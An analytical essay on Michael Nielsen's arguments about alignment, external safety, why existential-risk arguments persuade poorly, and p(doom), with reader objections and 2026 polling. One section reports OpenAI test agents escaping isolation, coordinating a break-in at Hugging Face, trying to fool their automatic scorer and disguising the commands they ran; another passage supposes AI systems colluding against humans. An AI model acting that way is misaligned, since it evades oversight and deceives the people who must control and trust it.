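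The market also doesn't pay for every kind of alignment work. In 2026 Nielsen explained that markets supply safety well when customers feel the effects of a failure quickly and can see what caused it. His best example is airlines, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm is slow to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with pollution. A flaw that stays hidden until an AI system is far more powerful is like asbestos in that its harm appears late. By Nielsen's own standard, companies may spend too little on finding such flaws, and people who look for them outside the market could be doing neglected work. He leaves some room for this by saying that nearly all technical alignment work, rather than all of it, serves business goals.

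The alternatives to alignment work that Nielsen recommends include governance, a pause or slowdown, and new institutions for controlling technology. He also points to differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones; d/acc, the technologist Vitalik Buterin's programme emphasising defence and decentralisation; and "coceleration", Nielsen's own word for advancing safety together with capabilities. He doesn't claim these add up to a solution. Asked what to do instead of alignment, he begins his answer with "I wish I knew". He notes that even work on defence increasingly requires AI, and so probably strengthens the companies he is trying not to strengthen.

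### One superintelligence or many

The instability of guardrails matters most if many people can build an ASI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raised the case in which a single ASI, often called a singleton, comes to dominate the world. Byrnes wrote that "alignment is the goal" in that scenario. A singleton could stop anyone from building an unsafe rival, so the future would depend on what it was trying to do.

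Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market supplies it well. He suspected that alignment work had so far hastened a singleton while making one less likely, and called the issue "very complicated". His reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Companies paid to make polite and obedient products won't necessarily discover how to give good aims to a system that nobody can correct. And if alignment work makes a singleton less likely, it makes a world with many ASIs more likely, which is where Nielsen thinks alignment helps least.

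Readers on LessWrong found other cases where alignment might do more than Nielsen allowed. One suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader thought an ASI could follow this principle because people have often foreseen dangers early. For example, physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission. Nielsen's 2026 essay opens with a counterexample. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert. An ASI might make fewer such mistakes, but the principle would restrain only the systems whose owners chose to adopt it.

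The same reader pointed out that AI systems could kill everyone without inventing anything. If they controlled ordinary robots and more and more of the infrastructure, they could collude to cut people off from what they need to live. Nielsen accepts that ASI might go rogue and treats this as a special case of too much concentrated power. But alignment could be much more useful here than his general argument implies, because the plot might fail if most of the systems running the infrastructure refused to join, whereas someone looking for a recipe for ruin needs only one system without guardrails. Many of the systems running the infrastructure would presumably be commercial products, and companies do apply their alignment techniques to those.

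A different reader objected that defences such as d/acc only give temporary protection, whereas an aligned ASI could provide a lasting solution because it could be more reliable than any human institution. Another replied that an ASI with that much authority would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. This second reader thought people might well solve technical alignment, but expected the resulting ASI to serve one state or corporation. If alignment turns out to be easy, the danger comes from the goals of the ASI's owners instead of the ASI itself. One commenter still thought alignment did more good than harm but, for much the same reasons as Nielsen, no longer considered it the top priority.

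A commenter also objected to Nielsen's claim that control is not fundamental. The commenter agreed that ASI could be dangerous whether or not people can control it, but argued that the right response depends on whether they can. If they can, they should concentrate on coordinating its development between companies and countries; if not, they should try to pause, or prepare to live alongside systems that direct themselves. Alignment research is one of the main ways to find out whether people can control ASI, and Nielsen's test for choosing work does not count this benefit.

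### Fireproofing the world

In *Which Future?* Nielsen separates technical alignment, which is work on AI systems themselves, from external alignment, which means making the world around them safe. He compares the problem to fire safety, where societies rely on fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and inspections rather than trying to invent a match that cannot start a harmful fire. According to figures he gave in 2025, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. He calls the idea of a powerful AI system that stays aligned "an oxymoron", and he thinks trying to build one is like trying to make the match safe.

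Nielsen also changed the emphasis of his remedy. In 2025 he recommended work on both governance and defensive technology, and said that a good resolution would require transformed governance. In 2026 he called governance and policy only a small part of external alignment, because laws cannot change what nature makes possible. He discussed technical defences such as buildings that keep out disease. He also wanted surveillance that mathematics or physics prevents the authorities from abusing. For example, cryptography could let a laboratory screen DNA orders without seeing the customer's design. He says nobody yet knows whether surveillance in general can be both effective and humane.

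One weakness of the comparison with fire is that people have had thousands of years to learn how fires start. A building code against an undiscovered danger is much harder to write, because someone has to find the danger first. Nielsen wants ASI to help increase the supply of safety, but anyone who uses an ASI to search for threats and design defences needs to trust that it is doing what they asked. Technical alignment may therefore be at least partly necessary for external alignment, even if it is a poor substitute for it.

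Nielsen reframes the problem as how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish while preserving humane values. He thinks every society will have to solve this repeatedly. Even ASIs that had wiped out humanity would need to worry about more powerful successors. On this view, the fact that a defence only buys time is no reason to reject it.

In the same essay, Nielsen admits that he is still tempted to work on ASI, partly because it may be the only way to help create a good future. He compares the choice to that of two physicists he admires. Joseph Rotblat left the wartime atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, and later led the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about treaties on nuclear weapons. John Wheeler stayed and regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner, since his brother had died fighting in Italy in 1944. Nielsen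 believes that Rotblat was right, but he is not completely certain. Wheeler's regret also applies to ASI, because if it would bring the medical advances that Nielsen expects, people it could have saved will die during each month of delay.

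## Why the case for or against existential risk is hard to argue

Whether a delay is worth its downsides depends on how dangerous ASI is, and experts disagree enormously about that. Nielsen contrasts this disagreement with time dilation, relativity's prediction that moving clocks run slow. As a teenager he thought the idea was obviously wrong, but he had to accept it because of a great many facts. Physicists settled the question remarkably quickly, and no serious physicist disputes time dilation now. In discussions of ASI, he sees people change their minds about small things but rarely about big ones, and he thinks the big changes happen mostly because their friends think differently.

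Nielsen at first thought the arguments on both sides were weak because of poor work. He came to think that the problem itself is extremely hard, like the foundations of quantum mechanics, where very able people also struggle to make progress. Without strong arguments to go on, many people choose a position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". The sceptical case, that the risks of ASI are ordinary and manageable, has also had less attention. Nielsen could find no work that argues it in as much depth as the best books on the other side, perhaps because "the sky is not falling" is an unpromising subject for a book.

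By 2025 Nielsen thought self-interest was too glib an explanation for the disagreement over existential risk. Many people who worry about the risk have given up fortunes, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He attributed the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in people's assumptions and in how much evidence they need. He compared it to an early twentieth-century dispute in which the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different toy models. Better models and decades of observation eventually produced a consensus.

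In 2023, Nielsen offered three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why it is so hard to argue for or against existential risk. He thinks they would hold whether or not the danger is real.

### A detailed warning can serve as instructions

The most direct way to argue for existential risk is to describe a concrete path to extinction. Each added detail makes the argument stronger, but it also helps anyone who wants to follow that path. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be much more convincing than the suggestion that a superintelligent AI might invent one, but they would let almost anyone build one. Nielsen compares this to your boss asking you to make the case for your own firing, when you would do well to argue badly on purpose. An AI investor once complained to him that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathised, but he thinks the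 vagueness is worth preserving.

The lack of a detailed scenario is normally a fair reason for sceptics to doubt a danger, but it counts for less when the people who worry have a good reason to keep quiet. But someone with a real recipe for ruin and someone with nothing at all would both decline to give details, so outsiders can't tell them apart.

One reader of the essay called this a false dichotomy, because a good argument needs far less detail than even a basic blueprint. Of two examples Nielsen gave in 2025, one supports this objection and the other weakens it. In the first, some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of these biologists persuaded one another without anyone making the organism, jointly published an explanation of the danger in the journal *Science*,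 and abandoned the work. In the second, the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee only that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Knowing that an easy method exists gives people a reason to look for it, and after McPhee published the remarks, at least two people came up with plausible designs.

Events in December 2026 provide a further test, although Nielsen wrote the essay three years earlier and did not make this comparison. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. Even so, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the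 discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In response to the warning, both companies brought forward their own move to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The blueprint objection is therefore at least partly right, since a warning without instructions can convince institutions and make them act. But Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and everyone else had to take the officials' word for it. Their word was enough to establish that a weakness existed, but not how severe it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the severity. The argument about ASI is mostly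 about severity. The cryptographers also had replacement standards ready, while nobody has a comparable fix for a recipe for ruin that works.

### A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm

Nielsen's second difficulty is that a strong enough argument for existential risk will probably change what people do and so prevent the disaster. If someone around 1940 had convincingly shown that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to build them. Climate change is a slower example. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that renewable energy use had typically been growing by about 15 per cent a year, and fossil fuel use by a few per cent at most, partly because people feared warming.

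Arguments for x-risk can both create the risk and avert it, because the same information can help a few people cause harm and move many others to prevent it. Which effect is larger depends on the details. One malicious reader might be enough to build the antimatter bomb, while stopping that reader could take the cooperation of several governments. Nielsen's broader point is that understanding a risk changes how people act, which in turn changes the risk.

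However, this makes a strong argument hard to confirm rather than hard to make. Climate scientists reached a consensus even as their warnings were beginning to change energy policy. Someone can also warn of what will happen if people carry on as they are, and that warning can be correct even if they stop.

Past warnings of catastrophe are hard for either side to use as evidence. Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole and the "population bomb", and neither led to the catastrophe that people feared. Governments largely dealt with the ozone hole through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, while urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly averted the population crisis. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to call the ozone hole a false alarm, and it is doubtful that warnings prevented a population disaster, as a worrier might claim. Nielsen thinks this difficulty is milder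 for sceptics than the problem of missing detail, and less specific to ASI.

### People can only describe what people can think of

If people can describe a path to extinction in detail, then by definition it does not require superhuman intelligence. Novelists face a similar limit when they write characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this limit "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall is not completely opaque, because an artificial superintelligence will still have to obey the laws of physics and will not be able to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

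People who worry about existential risk sound vague if they don't give a specific scenario, but if they do, critics can reply that it has little to do with ASI. Sceptics have a similar problem, because refuting every published scenario doesn't rule out those nobody has thought of. They also can't describe the defences an ASI might invent.

But people can sometimes understand a path that they could not have found. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on cryptographic attacks that Anthropic published that July, gives an example. One complete attack, on a scheme called HAWK, runs in a few hours against a weakened version of it. Anyone can check the attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result about the AES encryption standard is harder to check, because even a formal proof is only useful if experts agree that it proves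 the right statement.

An AI system might similarly find a path to catastrophe that no person would have thought of but that experts could verify. People would then not have to imagine what a superior mind could do, but the warning would come late, because such a system would already exist. Publishing the path would also bring back the danger of giving people instructions, since they may be able to follow a path that they can check step by step.

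One can also argue for an outcome without describing the path to it. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. But that confidence comes from a long record of games between strong and weak players, and there is no such record for ASI.

### Whether incidents persuade people when arguments don't

An actual incident avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to imagine it and a warning can no longer prevent it. Nielsen remarks in a footnote that people often become gradually more worried about existential risk, and he thinks this is because the risk comes to seem more concrete, not because of decisive evidence. His essay predates the most striking incident so far, so using that incident as a test goes beyond what he wrote.

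In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did, based on a total of six days the investigators spent working at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the AI evaluator METR writes that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and looked for answers to their tasks. In fact, 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most of those 700 were trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

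This is the kind of change of mind that Nielsen found rare, and it was caused by facts. But Cotra already investigated dangerous AI behaviour for a living, and she was worried before the incident made her more so. She felt that it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Not all her readers agreed. One suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't kept the test machines off the internet. They accepted the same facts but still needed an argument connecting those facts to extinction.

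Some people who study public opinion had expected a crisis to matter more than arguments. Before the break-in, the online magazine The Argument published a conversation in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make voters care more about AI and worried that the answer was a crisis. A fellow panellist compared this to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

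After the break-in, worry about AI was widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early that year, 41 per cent feared that some technology would end the human race. The two questions are too different to show a rise of 32 points. The later poll's "could threaten" is easier to agree with than the earlier poll's "will cause", and only the later question mentioned AI.

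Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the break-in, which gives a cleaner comparison, though the question is about daily life and not survival. In September 53 per cent thought AI would do them more harm than good, little changed from March. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found in a survey that June that concern was already growing before the incident. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, but that poll also followed warnings from industry figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the summer's breaches had prompted some leaders to "renew" calls for curbs, which suggests that they already wanted them. The polls therefore don't show that the break-in persuaded many people.

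Polls give more support to Nielsen's claim about tribes. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, after both groups had lived through the same three years of AI news, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives.

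Who gives a warning seems to matter too. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an argument that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for any warning where the evidence is withheld and people have to take those leaders' word for it.

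These surveys measure the public, whereas Nielsen was trying to explain a split among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI researchers to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a news article that did not mention existential risk. The texts fit Nielsen's diagnosis, since all three warnings are essays or stories and none is a tested model like the one that convinced physicists about time dilation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard that March, notes that little work has examined whether structured arguments change people's beliefs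 about the risk.

However, people may not need to agree about extinction before they act. Engagious tested six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, and respondents supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Even after months of news about rogue agents, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents doing it (33 per cent), and Nielsen had wished for that emphasis on human misuse in 2023.

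### The dispute over "probability of doom"

People often sum up their view of existential risk as one number, their "probability of doom" or p(doom). Nielsen declines to give one because the outcome depends on people's choices. He became frustrated when he heard people at AI companies quote theirs fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect. He calls the term a "conceptual hazard", meaning a concept whose use can itself lead people into mistakes. He thinks it mainly serves as marketing, since people stop and wonder why when someone they respect confidently gives a number.

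One reader replied that people usefully ask whether their side will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, even though the answers depend heavily on what people do. This reader also thought that p(doom) guards against complacency, because people at AI companies who assume that things will probably be fine keep working on capabilities and avoid raising objections, and a higher number might stop them. Nielsen fears that a high number makes people passive, and he and the reader could both be right about different people.

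Another reader showed how a probability can take account of choice. This reader put the chance that anyone will be alive in 100 years at 7 per cent, but at 98 per cent if all AI research magically stopped or if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute controlled it. The 91-point gap measures how much the reader thinks the choice matters, so Nielsen's complaint applies to a single unconditional number, not to probabilities in general.

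A third reader accepted that the estimate was informative because it came with a time span and an account of what would change it. Bare numbers usually lack both, so two people can give different figures because they are imagining different events. The reader proposed replacing p(doom) with two plus or minus signs, one for whether dangerous AI is far off and one for whether alignment is easy. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is close and alignment is hard would be "doom − −". The signs show why a person is worried, which a percentage does not, but they don't distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one.

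The chart also leaves out Nielsen's own main worry. Someone who thinks that ASI is decades away and that alignment is easy would score two pluses, but could still expect disaster because people will use obedient systems to find and use recipes for ruin. Adding a third sign, for whether society could withstand what well-aligned systems let people do, would at least include that worry.
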